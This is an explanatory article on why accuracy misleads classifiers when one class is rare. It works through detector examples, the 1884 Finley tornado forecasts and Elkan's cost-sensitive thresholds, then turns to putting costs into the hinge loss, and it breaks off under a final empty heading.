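# Why accuracy misleads when one class is rare, and how cost-sensitive training responds

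## How a detector that never raises an alarm can be 99.9% accurate

Binary classification is the task of sorting cases into two classes, such as fraudulent and legitimate payments, sick and healthy patients, or attacks and ordinary network traffic. A program that does this is called a classifier, and in machine learning it learns its rule from examples already labeled with the correct class. In many applications, one class is far rarer than the other, and the rare class is the one worth finding. Researchers call such data imbalanced. By convention, the rare class is called positive and the common class negative.

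Accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, is the most familiar measure of a classifier, but on imbalanced data it can be very high for a useless one. Meteorologists ran into this problem in 1884, and it has recurred many times in machine learning. Much of the work on it is called cost-sensitive learning, because the usual remedy starts by assigning a cost to each kind of error. Some researchers would train the classifier as usual and use the costs only to decide when to raise an alarm. Others use the costs in the training itself. Still others argue, more pessimistically, that rarity limits any detector, however it is trained.

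In an invented example, a network monitor records 100,000 events, of which 100 are attacks. Detector A never raises an alarm. Detector B catches 90 of the attacks but also raises 999 false alarms. A classifies 99.9% of the events correctly and B classifies 98.991% correctly, so someone choosing by accuracy would pick A, even though it catches no attacks.

### Four outcomes and the rates that come from them

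A detector can raise an alarm on an attack (a true positive) or miss it (a false negative). It can raise an alarm on an ordinary event (a false positive) or leave it alone (a true negative). The counts of these four outcomes make up the detector's confusion matrix. Textbooks usually print the matrix as a two-by-two square; with one row per detector, the example looks like this:

| | True positives | False negatives | False positives | True negatives |
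|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0 | 100 | 0 | 99,900 |
| Detector B | 90 | 10 | 999 | 98,901 |

Prevalence, written π, is the share of all cases that are positive, here 100 in 100,000, or 0.001. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of positives that the detector catches, which is 0 for A and 0.90 for B. Specificity is the share of negatives that it does not flag, which is 1 for A and 0.99 for B. Precision is the share of alarms that are real positives. Of B's 1,089 alarms, 90 are real, so its precision is 8.3%. A's precision is undefined because it raises no alarms.

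Sensitivity and specificity are each measured within one class. *Optimal Decision Theory for Diagnostic Testing*, a paper on antibody tests, points out that neither definition refers to a population, so neither rate changes just because positives become more or less common. Precision and accuracy do change, because they combine results from both classes. If half the traffic were attacks, B's precision would be 98.9%.

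Most detectors compute a score for each event, with higher scores for more suspicious events, and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold can only add alarms, so sensitivity rises or stays the same while specificity falls or stays the same. With a high enough threshold the detector never raises an alarm, like A, and with a low enough one it always does. Both are trivial classifiers, which give every case the same label.

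The score is often an estimate of the probability that the event is an attack. Such estimates are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so that about 8% of events with a score of 8% turn out to be attacks. A model can rank events well without being calibrated. Zadrozny and Elkan, in *Obtaining calibrated probability estimates from decision trees and naive Bayesian classifiers*, observe that naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, tends to rank cases well but give scores too close to 0 or 1. Those scores are good enough for an analyst who only wants the hundred most suspicious events, but an analyst who has to weigh the chance of an attack against the cost of an alarm needs calibrated ones.

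### How little a missed attack takes off accuracy

Splitting the correct predictions by class shows where the attacks go. With P positives and N negatives:

accuracy = (TP + TN) / (P + N)

= [P / (P + N)] · (TP / P) + [N / (P + N)] · (TN / N)

= π · sensitivity + (1 − π) · specificity

For B this gives 0.001 × 0.90 + 0.999 × 0.99 = 0.98991. For A it gives 0 + 0.999 × 1 = 0.999. At this prevalence, going from missing every attack to catching them all adds only a tenth of a percentage point to accuracy. B's 90 catches add 0.09 points, while its false alarms, on just 1% of ordinary events, subtract almost exactly one point. Weiss's *Mining with Rarity* gives a milder case with nine negatives to every positive, where performance on the common class counts nine times as much as performance on the rare class, compared with 999 times in the network example.

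Detector A, which never raises an alarm, has sensitivity 0 and specificity 1, so its accuracy is 1 − π. Bulgakov and Turchin (2026), in *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction*, derive the same figure for a classifier that always predicts the majority class. Any accuracy on imbalanced data should be compared with this figure. Starting from A's predictions, every attack caught adds one correct answer and every false alarm removes one, so a detector is more accurate than A only if more than half of its alarms are real. With 90 catches, B could raise at most 89 false alarms among 99,900 ordinary events and still be more accurate than A.

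B's failure on this test depends as much on how rare attacks are in the traffic as on B itself. If attacks made up 5% of events and B's two rates stayed the same, B would score 98.55% and A 95%. B scores higher than A when attacks make up more than about 1.1% of events.

Real data can be nearly as imbalanced as the invented case. *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* (Musayev, 2026) describes a public set of credit-card transactions as one of the most heavily used benchmarks for imbalanced classification. The set contains 492 frauds in 284,807 transactions. A system that approved every payment would be right 284,315 times, an accuracy of 99.83%.

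The oldest well-known case comes from weather forecasting. In the spring of 1884, J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued experimental tornado forecasts for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pools the results into a confusion matrix. Finley forecast a tornado 100 times and was right 28 times. He missed another 23 tornadoes, and 2,680 of his forecasts of no tornado were correct. Overall, 96.6% of his 2,803 forecasts were correct. Two months after Finley published, G. K. Gilbert replied that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2%, without any study of the weather records. To beat that score, Finley needed more than half of his tornado forecasts to be right, but only 28% were.

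Still, Finley had predicted more than half of the tornadoes. Counting errors cannot show whether that was worth 72 false warnings, because the answer depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

### Pricing the errors

The cost ratio ρ is C_FN/C_FP, where C_FN is the cost of a false negative and C_FP is the cost of a false positive. If correct predictions cost nothing, a detector's total cost, in units of C_FP, is ρ times its number of false negatives plus its number of false positives. Correct predictions may also have a cost, since somebody has to deal with a real attack after the alarm. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues, 2025) handles this by defining each error's cost as the excess over the cost of a correct prediction for the same case. The remaining cost is the same for every classifier, so it does not affect their ranking.

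| Cost ratio ρ | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cheaper detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1,009 | A |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,099 | A |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,999 | B |

At ρ = 1 the cost is the number of errors, so ranking by accuracy and ranking by cost give the same result. A is the better choice there, because B raises 999 false alarms to prevent 90 missed attacks, and each error does the same damage. This looks odd only because almost nobody believes that the two errors are equally bad in network security.

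*Optimal Decision Theory for Diagnostic Testing* defends accuracy as a target, arguing that classifying samples correctly matters most to patients and that sensitivity and specificity are subordinate to it. This argument holds to the extent that false positives and false negatives do about equal harm. A doctor might accept that assumption for some tests but would reject it for many others.

In the middle row of the table, where ρ = 10, the two kinds of error have unequal costs, but the more accurate detector, A, still has a slightly lower total cost. Compared with A, B reduces the cost of missed attacks by 90ρ and adds 999 in false alarms, so B has the lower total once ρ exceeds 999/90, or 11.1. Always raising an alarm costs 99,900 whatever ρ is, which is less than B's total only when ρ exceeds about 9,890. Between those two values, B costs less than either trivial classifier. Accuracy doesn't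 depend on ρ, so it stays at 99.900% for A and 98.991% for B even when B has the lower cost.

The same calculation applies to Finley's forecasts. They prevented 28 misses but gave 72 false warnings, so they were better than never forecasting a tornado if an unannounced tornado was more than about 2.6 times as harmful as a false warning. Within months of Finley's paper, the philosopher C. S. Peirce published a formula for the average profit per prediction, which Murphy thinks may be the first analytical treatment of the economic value of weather forecasts. According to the National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*, the Army's General William B. Hazen ended the forecasts in 1887 because he believed that "the harm done by such a prediction would eventually be greater" than the harm from the tornado. Hazen may have been wrong, but he did at least judge the forecasts by the harm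 they might do or prevent.

### Rarity is one thing and unequal cost is another

Most explanations of why accuracy misleads blame class imbalance. Wang, Zhao and Hoi (2012), in *Cost-Sensitive Online Classification*, for instance, call accuracy inappropriate for imbalanced data because a trivial learner that labels everything negative can score very well. Lombardo and colleagues instead blame the unequal costs of errors, and see nothing inherently wrong with predicting only the majority class. In their example, 20 cases in 100 are positive, a false positive costs 1 and a false negative costs 9. A classifier that never predicts the positive class is 80% accurate, while one that catches 15 of the 20 positives and raises 30 false alarms is 65% accurate. The first classifier's errors cost 180 in total and the second's cost 75, so accuracy ranks the costlier classifier higher, even though the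 positive class is not especially rare.

When a missed case and a false alarm cost the same, total cost is proportional to the number of errors, so accuracy ranks detectors correctly whether positives are one case in two or one in a thousand. When the costs differ, rarity makes the mistake of relying on accuracy harder to notice. A detector that never raises an alarm scores an obviously poor 50% on balanced data, but at a prevalence of 0.001 it scores 99.9% and looks excellent.

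It is easy to see why people run the two together. In fraud, intrusion and disease the rare class is usually also the expensive one to miss. The two quantities also merge in the formula for expected cost. Per event, and in units of one false alarm, that cost is

ρ · π · (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − π) · (1 − specificity).

The first term multiplies prevalence by the cost ratio. Drummond and Holte use this in *C4.5, Class Imbalance, and Cost Sensitivity* to put both on a single scale, and they note that costs can exactly balance the class distribution. In the network example, this happens at ρ = 999, where missing every attack costs as much as raising a false alarm on every ordinary event. The choice between detectors is then the same as with equally common classes and equal costs.

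Prevalence and the cost ratio affect the decision in the same way, but they are different quantities. Maloof (2003), in *Learning when data sets are imbalanced and when costs are unequal*, says that learning from imbalanced data and learning with unequal costs are "not the same problem", although similar methods work for both. Prevalence is a fact about the traffic that anyone with reliable labels can count, whereas the cost ratio is a judgement about harm on which competent people may disagree. A team's training data may contain the wrong share of attacks, or the share may be right and the cost ratio wrong. Correcting the class balance without considering costs can even make matters worse, and Lombardo and colleagues warn that it may bring no benefit where missing the rare class costs no more than a false alarm.

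Rarity also causes a shortage of examples, which is a problem unrelated to cost. Weiss distinguishes relative rarity, a small share of the data, from absolute rarity, a small number of examples. One per cent of a thousand cases is ten, while one per cent of ten million is a hundred thousand. A training set with ten positives may contain no examples of some kinds of attack, and no choice of ρ will supply them.

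### How ordinary training arrives at the trivial classifier

Somebody might write A in one line of code, but ordinary training can produce it too. In *Machine Learning from Imbalanced Data Sets 101*, Provost traces this to two assumptions in most learning algorithms: that the goal is maximum accuracy, and that the classifier will meet the same mix of cases in use as in training. If 99% of the data belong to one class, a learner will struggle to beat the 99% accuracy that comes from always naming that class. Given these assumptions, Provost writes, returning the trivial classifier is "the intelligent thing to do".

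Aiming for accuracy affects a detector mostly through the threshold at which it raises an alarm. If an event has probability p of being an attack, an alarm is wrong with probability 1 − p and silence is wrong with probability p, so an alarm gives fewer errors only when p is above 0.5. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, notes that standard learners implicitly use this threshold because their designers aim for accuracy. The threshold is wrong when the two kinds of error have different costs. In Elkan's example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate. When correct predictions cost nothing, the right threshold is 1/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the cost of a missed attack divided by the cost of a false alarm. At ρ = 100, this is about 1%.

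The same effect occurs in decision trees, which divide the training cases by a series of tests and label each final group, or leaf, with its majority class. Suppose that one test on the network data puts exactly the 1,089 events on which detector B raises an alarm into one leaf. Attacks make up 8.3% of that leaf and about 0.01% of the other (10 of 98,911 events). Events in the first leaf are roughly 800 times as likely to be attacks, but both shares are below 50%, so both leaves get the label "ordinary" and the tree behaves exactly like detector A. If the threshold were 5% instead of 50%, the first leaf would get the label "attack" and the tree would match detector B.

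Most tree methods then prune branches that do not reduce the estimated number of errors, to keep the tree from memorising accidents in the training data. A split into two leaves with the same label does not reduce errors, so it is a natural candidate for pruning. Elkan reports that C4.5, a widely used tree-learning program, often prunes the whole tree to a single node when all classes but one are rare. Weiss adds that practitioners working with extremely skewed data often see a sensitivity of 0 for the rare class, because the learner has generated no rules for it.

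Collapse is common but not inevitable. It depends on whether positives outnumber negatives in some regions of the data, which can happen even when positives are very rare overall. On the card data, with fraud at 0.17%, Musayev's random forest (a large collection of decision trees that vote) reached an F1 of 0.861 at the default threshold of 0.5. F1 combines precision and sensitivity, and would be 0 for a classifier that never flagged a fraud.

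Zadrozny and Elkan encountered this collapse in a charity's records of past donors, with 95,412 people for training and 96,367 for testing. The charity wanted to know whom to ask again, at $0.68 per letter. About 5% of them gave. C4.5 with pruning produced a tree with a single leaf, which predicted "no donation" for everyone. The tree was 95% accurate, but using it would have raised nothing because the charity would have written to no one. Predicting that everyone would donate is only about 5% accurate, yet writing to everyone in the test set made a profit of $10,560.

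A small change made the single leaf useful. Zadrozny and Elkan also tried giving every person the same estimated probability of donating, the overall 5%, which is the only estimate a single leaf provides. They then selected a person only if that probability times the person's predicted gift exceeded the price of the letter. This made $12,252. Their best method, which estimated a separate probability for each person from an unpruned tree, made $14,741.

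## The case for ordinary training with a threshold set by cost

Zadrozny and Elkan made the charity's single-leaf tree more profitable by changing only the rule that turned its estimate into a decision. Elkan's general advice is likewise to train on the data as they are, estimate a probability for each case, and then choose the label with the lower expected cost. In *How to deal with the case when one class is rare*, a reply to a question in the data-mining newsletter KDnuggets, Elkan (2001) wrote that a paper on this approach "answers precisely this question".

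Under this approach the costs affect only the threshold, so an organisation that changes its judgement of the harm can adjust the threshold without retraining the model.

### From four costs to one threshold

Each of the four outcomes can have its own cost:

| | Actually negative | Actually positive |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | C_TN | C_FN |
| Alarm | C_FP | C_TP |

Elkan sets two "reasonableness" conditions for such a matrix, C_FP > C_TN and C_FN > C_TP, which require a mistake to cost more than the correct prediction for the same kind of case. Real costs can violate this requirement. If alarms come too late to limit the damage, responding to an attack may cost more than ignoring it, so that C_TP exceeds C_FN. An alarm is then the worse choice for both attacks and ordinary events, and the best detector is A, which never raises one and needs no model. If only the first condition fails, the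 best policy is to flag everything, which doesn't require a model either.

Suppose that both conditions hold and that an event has probability p of being an attack. The expected costs of the two choices are

alarm: (1 − p) · C_FP + p · C_TP

no alarm: (1 − p) · C_TN + p · C_FN

An alarm is at least as cheap as silence when

p · (C_FN − C_TP) ≥ (1 − p) · (C_FP − C_TN).

The left side is the expected saving from catching an attack, and the right side is the expected waste from disturbing an ordinary event. The two sides are equal at the threshold

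t* = (C_FP − C_TN) / (C_FP − C_TN + C_FN − C_TP).

When correct predictions have zero cost, dividing the numerator and denominator by C_FP gives t* = 1/(1 + ρ). Adding a cost for handling caught attacks raises the threshold only a little. If a false alarm costs 1, a missed attack 100 and a caught attack 20, the threshold is 1/81 (1.2%) instead of 1/101 (1.0%).

Prevalence does not appear in the formula. It affects the decision only through p, which is low for most events when attacks are rare.

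At ρ = 100 the threshold is 0.99%. If an event has a 3% chance of being an attack, raising an alarm has an expected cost of 0.97 and staying silent has an expected cost of 3, so the detector should raise the alarm. At a 0.5% chance the expected costs are 0.995 and 0.5, so it should stay silent. Accepting the cost ratio therefore means accepting that some events that are 97% likely to be harmless should be investigated, even though an analyst may find this absurd.

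The threshold also agrees with the earlier comparison of total costs. Attacks made up 8.3% of the decision-tree leaf that matched detector B's alarms, and t* falls below 8.3% once ρ exceeds 11.1, the same value above which B had a lower total cost than A.

Thresholds this low also arise in lending and medicine. SLDS LMU's *Cost-Sensitive Learning*, a set of university lecture slides, describes a lender who loses 1,000 on a default and 10 on turning away a sound client. The ratio is again 100, so the lender should refuse anyone with more than about a 1% chance of defaulting. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) discusses an American guideline that recommends preventive treatment to women whose predicted five-year risk of breast cancer is above 1.7%. By the simple formula, that threshold implies that a missed cancer is about 58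 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. Dominitz and Manski found no rationale for the figure in the guideline's documentation, and they think it curious that the same threshold applies to women of different ages and states of health.

### The German bank loans

Writing down four costs is easy to get wrong. A well-known public dataset on German loan applicants came with this cost matrix, in which the positive class is the customer who would default:

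| | Would default | Would repay |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the loan | 0 | 1 |
| Grant the loan | 5 | 0 |

The cost matrix assigns 0 to correct decisions, 5 to lending to a defaulter, for the lost principal, and 1 to refusing a good customer, for the forgone profit. The top row, which holds the costs of refusing a loan, is therefore 0 for a defaulter and 1 for a good customer. Elkan points out that these two entries must be equal, because a bank that refuses a loan has the same cash flow whoever the applicant was.

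The error appears when the matrix is used to compare two groups of customers. The first group has four customers, one for each cell of the matrix. The bank earns 1 from the good customer it lends to, loses 5 on the defaulter it lends to and gets nothing from the two it refuses, so it loses 4 overall. The second group has four good customers who all receive loans and repay them, so the bank earns 4. The bank's results differ by 8, but the matrix gives total costs of 6 and 0, a difference of only 6. The matrix measures costs for good customers from the profit the bank could have made, but for defaulters from the bank's position before the decision. This understates the bank's profit by 1 for each good customer, and the second group has two more of them, which accounts for the missing 2.

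A coherent version has 0 in both cells of the top row, 5 for a loan to a defaulter and −1 for a loan to a good customer. The original matrix misstates the bank's gains and losses, but it leads to the same decisions about whom to refuse. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, note that adding a constant to one column of a cost matrix never changes the best choice, because it adds the same expected amount to both actions. Subtracting 1 from the "would repay" column turns the original matrix into the coherent one, and both give a threshold of 1/6.

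A slightly different mistake would do real damage. Suppose someone enters the profit of 1 as a gain when the bank lends to a good customer and again as a loss when the bank refuses one. The gap in that column is now 2, which raises the threshold from 1/6 (17%) to 2/7 (29%). To prevent this, Elkan recommends counting benefits instead of costs and measuring them all from the bank's position before it decides.

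### Weighting the data to move the threshold

Some learning programs return only a label and leave no threshold to adjust. Elkan's first theorem shows how to get the right decisions from them by changing the training data. If a learner uses the threshold p0 and the costs call for t*, one should multiply the number of negatives by

[t* / (1 − t*)] · [(1 − p0) / p0].

The formula is easiest to follow in odds, the probability of an attack divided by the probability of an ordinary event. Counting every negative w times divides the odds for every event by w. An event at the cost threshold has odds of t*/(1 − t*), and its new odds should equal p0/(1 − p0), so that it lies at the learner's threshold. Solving for w gives the theorem's formula.

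Most learners use p0 = 0.5, which makes the second factor 1. The first factor is 1/ρ when correct predictions cost nothing. For the 99,900 ordinary events in the network example, this gives:

| Cost ratio ρ | Threshold t* | Weight on each negative | The negatives count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 | 99,900 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 1/10 | 9,990 |
| 100 | 0.99% | 1/100 | 999 |
| 999 | 0.1% | 1/999 | 100 |

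The last row shows the common remedy of balancing the classes, which gives 100 attacks and 100 ordinary events equal influence. At ρ = 100 this gives attacks too much weight, since ordinary events should still outweigh them by about ten to one. A balanced detector raises an alarm whenever the probability of an attack is above 0.1%. For an event with a 0.2% chance of being an attack, the alarm has an expected cost of 0.998 and an expected saving of only 0.2.

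Balancing thus sets a cost ratio that nobody chose. On the card data, it treats missing a fraud as 578 times as bad as blocking a legitimate payment. It can also set the ratio too low. The German data has 700 good customers and 300 bad ones, so balancing gives a ratio of 2.3, less than half of the 5 in the bank's own matrix. SLDS LMU lists the ratio of class sizes as a common heuristic for costs, and Ling and Sheng mention it as a stopgap for when nobody knows the true costs. The heuristic makes little sense as an estimate of harm, because if attacks became ten times as common, it would rate each missed attack as about a tenth as harmful.

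A team can change the effective ratio of negatives to positives by weighting negatives in the loss, deleting some of them, or duplicating positives. In principle, all three lead to the same decisions as moving the threshold. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) derives the effect of weighting from the training loss. For any loss that is lowest when the prediction equals the true probability, the best prediction under class weights is each class's true probability times its weight, rescaled to sum to one. Weighting therefore multiplies the odds by a constant, as deleting or duplicating examples does.

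Deleting negatives until 999 remain throws away almost 99% of the traffic records, while duplicating positives can lead a learner to memorise the copies. Ling and Sheng describe a compromise called rejection sampling, which draws each case once and keeps it with a probability proportional to the cost of misclassifying it. At ρ = 100, it keeps every attack and keeps each ordinary event with a probability of 1%. Elkan adds that the mix of cases among the negatives must stay the same, and deleting the "boring" ones by hand would change it.

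### Correcting the probabilities for a new base rate

A model trained on one mix of cases gives the wrong probabilities for another. Elkan's second theorem corrects them. If an event has probability p of being an attack in a population where the share of attacks is b, then in a population where the share is b′ its probability is

p′ = b′(p − pb) / (b − pb + b′p − bb′).

In terms of odds, this multiplies p/(1 − p) by the new base-rate odds, b′/(1 − b′), and divides by the old ones, b/(1 − b). For any number of classes, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) multiplies each class's probability by the ratio of its new share to its old one, then rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1.

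Suppose the share of attacks in the traffic rises from 0.1% to 5%. An event that used to have an 8.3% chance of being an attack now has an 83% chance. The model doesn't need retraining, and t* stays the same because the costs have not changed.

The theorem also shows how far balancing distorts the scores. Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of attacks and ordinary events gives an event a score of 90%. With b = 0.5 and b′ = 0.001, the true probability is 0.89%, which is below the threshold for ρ = 100, so the detector should not raise an alarm. At these costs, the right threshold for the balanced model's scores is about 91%. Anyone who reads its 90% as a true probability, or leaves the threshold at 50%, will raise far too many alarms.

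Elkan sees one good use for balanced training data. If nobody knows the base rate when training starts, a team can train at b = 0.5 and convert the probabilities once it has measured the real rate.

The formula assumes that attacks and ordinary events each look as they did before, and that only their proportions have changed. A wave of the same attacks satisfies this assumption, but a new kind of attack does not, and the formula will then give a wrong probability without warning.

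### Reasons to leave the training data alone

If moving the threshold and weighting the data are equivalent in principle, the choice between them depends on practical considerations. Maloof found that sampling, moving the threshold and adjusting costs all produced detectors on the same ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate. The threshold is by far the easiest to change. A security team that revises ρ from 100 to 50 only has to change one number, but it would have to retrain the model if it had built ρ into the training data. Two departments with different costs can also share one model and set their own thresholds.

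Elkan also argues that rebalancing hardly changes what some learners learn. A Bayesian classifier builds a separate description of each class and combines the two using the base rate. Changing the class proportions in the training set changes the base rate but not the descriptions.

A decision tree algorithm chooses tests that split the cases into groups that are as pure as possible, as measured by an impurity formula. One such formula is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of positives in a group. Elkan proves that, with this formula, the choice of test does not depend on the class proportions. Changing the proportions multiplies the total impurity of every candidate test by the same factor, so the best test remains the best. The entropy formula in C4.5 lacks this property, but Elkan expects the class proportions to have only a small effect on the choice of test, because all the impurity formulas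 have similar shapes.

Pruning is the exception, since it can reduce a tree on rare-class data to a single leaf. Elkan recommends leaving the tree unpruned and smoothing the estimates in its leaves. Under Laplace smoothing, a leaf with k positives among n cases gets the estimate (k + 1)/(n + 2), so even a leaf with two cases of the same class doesn't get an estimate of 0 or 1. But this smoothing can push estimates above a low threshold. A leaf with no attacks among 50 events gets an estimate of 1/52, or 1.9%, and at ρ = 100 the detector would flag everything in it. Smoothing towards the base rate of 0.1% instead of towards one half avoids the problem.

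Elkan limits the recommendation to Bayesian and tree methods, and the argument about descriptions and splits doesn't apply to neural networks or support vector machines. Whether weighting changes what those models learn has to be tested experimentally.

### When the scores are not probabilities

The most common objection is that t* applies to true probabilities, while models produce estimates. In *Class Probability Estimation and Cost-Sensitive Classification Decisions*, Margineantu (2002) notes that these estimates have often proved inaccurate, and proposes reducing the cost of the decisions directly instead of improving the probabilities overall. The problem is worse for rare classes because the threshold is so low. Confusing 0.5% with 2% is a small error by most standards, but it reverses the decision at ρ = 100.

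The problem is more basic for support vector machines because their scores are not probabilities. The sign of the score f gives the class, but a score of 0.7 does not mean a 70% chance that the example is positive.

Recalibration answers both complaints to some extent. The best-known method, which John Platt published in 1999 for support vector machines, fits an S-shaped curve,

p = 1 / (1 + exp(A·f + B)),

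to cases that the model did not train on. It has only two numbers to estimate, A and B, so it can work with fairly few positives, but it can go wrong if the true relation between score and probability has another shape. When the distortion comes from known class weights, Autor and colleagues show that one can remove it exactly, by dividing each class's prediction by its weight and rescaling. They add that whether the result matches observed frequencies remains an empirical question for each application.

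Another reply is to search for a threshold that works on the data instead of using t*. Sheng and Ling (2006), in *Thresholding for Making Classifiers Cost-sensitive*, do this by cross-validation. They split the training data into parts, score each part with a model trained on the others, compute the total cost at every possible threshold, and keep the threshold with the lowest total. If two thresholds tie, they prefer the one in the wider valley of the cost curve, where a small shift does less harm. The scores only have to rank the cases well, so the method suits an overconfident naive Bayes model, and the same search would work on the raw scores of a support vector machine.

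Sheng and Ling compared a searched threshold with the theoretical one on twelve small datasets, using C4.5 and making one kind of error between 2 and 20 times as costly as the other. The searched threshold clearly did better on nine datasets and gave identical results on one. This counts against trusting C4.5's probabilities, but it supports training first and setting the threshold afterwards. Musayev considers the general benefit of tuning thresholds already well supported by work that includes a test on 138 drug-discovery datasets. However, none of Sheng and Ling's datasets was very imbalanced, as the rarest class in any of them made up 6% of the cases.

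The German loans show both the benefit and the danger of searching for a threshold. In *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, part of the documentation for the Python library scikit-learn, a model with the usual threshold of 0.5 has a cost of 232 on a held-out quarter of the applicants. Refusing all 250 of them would have cost only 175. Cross-validation picks a threshold of 0.02, which lowers the cost to 134. By Elkan's formula, the threshold should have been 1/6 (a comment in the code gives 1/5, which is 1/ρ instead of 1/(1 + ρ)). The wide gap between 0.02 and 1/6 suggests that the model was overconfident, that 750 training cases were too few to set the threshold reliably, or both.

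When the developers searched for a threshold on the same cases that had trained the model, they got 0.28 instead of 0.02. The model had fitted those cases so closely that a wide range of thresholds appeared to have almost no misclassification cost. A threshold search therefore needs cases the model was not trained on, but when one class is rare, there are few positives to set aside. In the network example, a fifth of the data contains about 20 attacks. At ρ = 100, one low-scoring attack counts as much as 100 false alarms, which is enough to move the chosen threshold a long way. With so few positives, it may be safer to use a well-calibrated model with the theoretical threshold.

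### When every case has its own costs

A missed card fraud costs roughly the amount of the payment, so a single ρ, which treats all missed positives as equally bad, is wrong for card fraud. Elkan gives an illustrative table of benefits for a payment of x dollars. Refusing a fraud is worth $20, because it may prevent further fraud, and refusing a legitimate payment loses $20 by annoying the customer. Approving a fraud loses x, and approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of x.

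The expected-cost rule needs no change. The bank should refuse when the expected benefit of refusing is the greater, which happens when the probability of fraud is at least

(20 + 0.02x) / (40 + 1.02x).

| Payment | Refuse when the probability of fraud is at least |
|---|---|
| $10 | 40% |
| $100 | 15% |
| $1,000 | 3.8% |
| $10,000 | 2.1% |

No single class weight could produce this table. The bank could weight each training case by its own cost, but it would have to retrain the model whenever the costs changed. If the model gives it probabilities, the bank only has to do the calculation for each payment.

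Often the costs are also unknown when the decision is made. The charity, for example, didn't know how much a person would give. Zadrozny and Elkan's *Learning and Making Decisions When Costs and Probabilities are Both Unknown* (2001) deals with this by learning two models, one for the probability of a donation and one for its amount. They warn that the two are generally not independent, so the estimate of the amount needs a correction for bias.

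How much this helps depends on the case. A scikit-learn example applies similar benefits, in euros, to the card data, using half of the payments as a test set. Approving every payment earned €221,445. A logistic regression with the usual threshold of 0.5 earned €244,920, and lowering the threshold to 0.03 raised this to €249,433, so most of the gain came from using a model rather than from changing its threshold. The example used one threshold for payments of every size, so it doesn't show what setting a threshold for each payment could have added.

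### When the model has the wrong shape

Recalibration and threshold searches can't repair a model that ranks cases badly because it is too simple. Dominitz and Manski examine this problem for treatment decisions. They use maximum regret, which is the largest expected loss, compared with the best decisions, over all the ways the world might be. With unlimited data, a correctly specified model and the optimal threshold, maximum regret is zero whatever the costs are. This strongly supports Elkan's advice in theory, and they quote that advice with approval. They also say they are "perplexed" that advocates of weighting do not explain why imbalance is a problem.

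But the result depends on the model being correct. In one of their computations, patients fall into four groups and the optimal threshold is 0.8. A logistic model, whose predicted risk can only rise or only fall from one group to the next, had a maximum regret of at least 0.40 at each of the nine thresholds they tried. A planner with no data could have kept maximum regret to 0.20. When they assumed that the true risk never falls from one group to the next, so that the models had roughly the right shape, linear and logistic models both had a maximum regret of 0.08 or less at the best threshold.

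The case for ordinary training is strongest when the model is flexible enough to get the probabilities about right, at least near the threshold t*. A model that is too simple will get some probabilities wrong, and these errors do the least harm far from t*, but ordinary training doesn't take the location of t* into account.

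## The case for putting costs into the hinge loss

The main argument for cost-sensitive training is that some models are too simple to get every probability right. If a missed attack costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, such a model may make less costly errors when it is trained with the cost ratio ρ, because a threshold chosen after training can't recover a distinction the model never learned.

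Wang and colleagues used the argument to design two algorithms for data streams, where a learner receives one event at a time. They put ρ into the hinge loss, the loss used to train support vector machines.

### Why training does not count errors directly

A linear model computes a score for each event, f = w · x, by multiplying each feature in x by a learned weight in w and adding the results. The model raises an alarm when f is positive. With labels y = +1 for attacks and −1 for ordinary events, the product yf is positive whenever the model is right.

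Weights that minimize the number of errors, or their total cost, are hard to find directly. A small change in the weights usually moves no event across the boundary, so the errors stay the same, and an algorithm that improves the weights in small steps cannot tell which direction is better. Lin, Lee and Wahba (2000) add in *Support Vector Machines for Classification in Nonstandard Situations* that the cost of errors can have several local minima, where a search may stop even though better weights exist elsewhere.

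The common solution, which Scott (2010), in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Classification with Label-Dependent Costs*, analyses in general form, is to minimise a more convenient function called a surrogate loss. A convex surrogate is shaped like a bowl, so any local minimum is also the global one. The hinge loss is such a function:

max(0, 1 − yf).

An attack with a score of 2 has no loss. At a score of 0.4, the model still flags the attack, but the loss is 0.6 because the score is less than 1 above the boundary. This required distance of 1 is called the margin. At a score of −1.5, the model misses the attack and the loss is 2.5.

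Every error has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the total loss is at least the number of errors, and a low total guarantees few errors. But one attack with a score of −50 adds 51 to the loss, as much as 51 errors right at the boundary, so a few extreme cases can pull the weights away from the solution with the fewest errors.

### Two goals that lead to the same count

Wang and colleagues consider two measures that a user might care about. One is the total cost of the errors, which in units of one false alarm is ρ · FN + FP, where FN and FP are the numbers of false negatives and false positives. The other is a weighted sum of sensitivity and specificity, with weights η_p and η_n that add up to 1. (With equal weights it is called balanced accuracy.) With P positives and N negatives, this sum depends on the same kind of count:

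weighted sum = η_p · (1 − FN/P) + η_n · (1 − FP/N)

= 1 − (η_n/N) · (ρ · FN + FP), where ρ = (η_p · N) / (η_n · P).

Maximising the weighted sum of sensitivity and specificity and minimising the cost therefore both mean minimising ρ · FN + FP, with different values of ρ. Equal weights on sensitivity and specificity give ρ = 999. Detector B misses 10 attacks and raises 999 false alarms, so its weighted count is 999 × 10 + 999 = 10,989. Its weighted sum is 1 − 0.5 × 10,989/99,900 = 0.945, the average of its 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity.

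This is the same ratio of 999 that results from balancing the classes, so the average of sensitivity and specificity also implies a cost ratio that nobody chose. The average also depends on N/P, which a learner working on a stream doesn't know in advance. Wang and colleagues suggest estimating N/P from the events seen so far, but the total cost can be used without that estimate.

### A wider margin or a steeper slope

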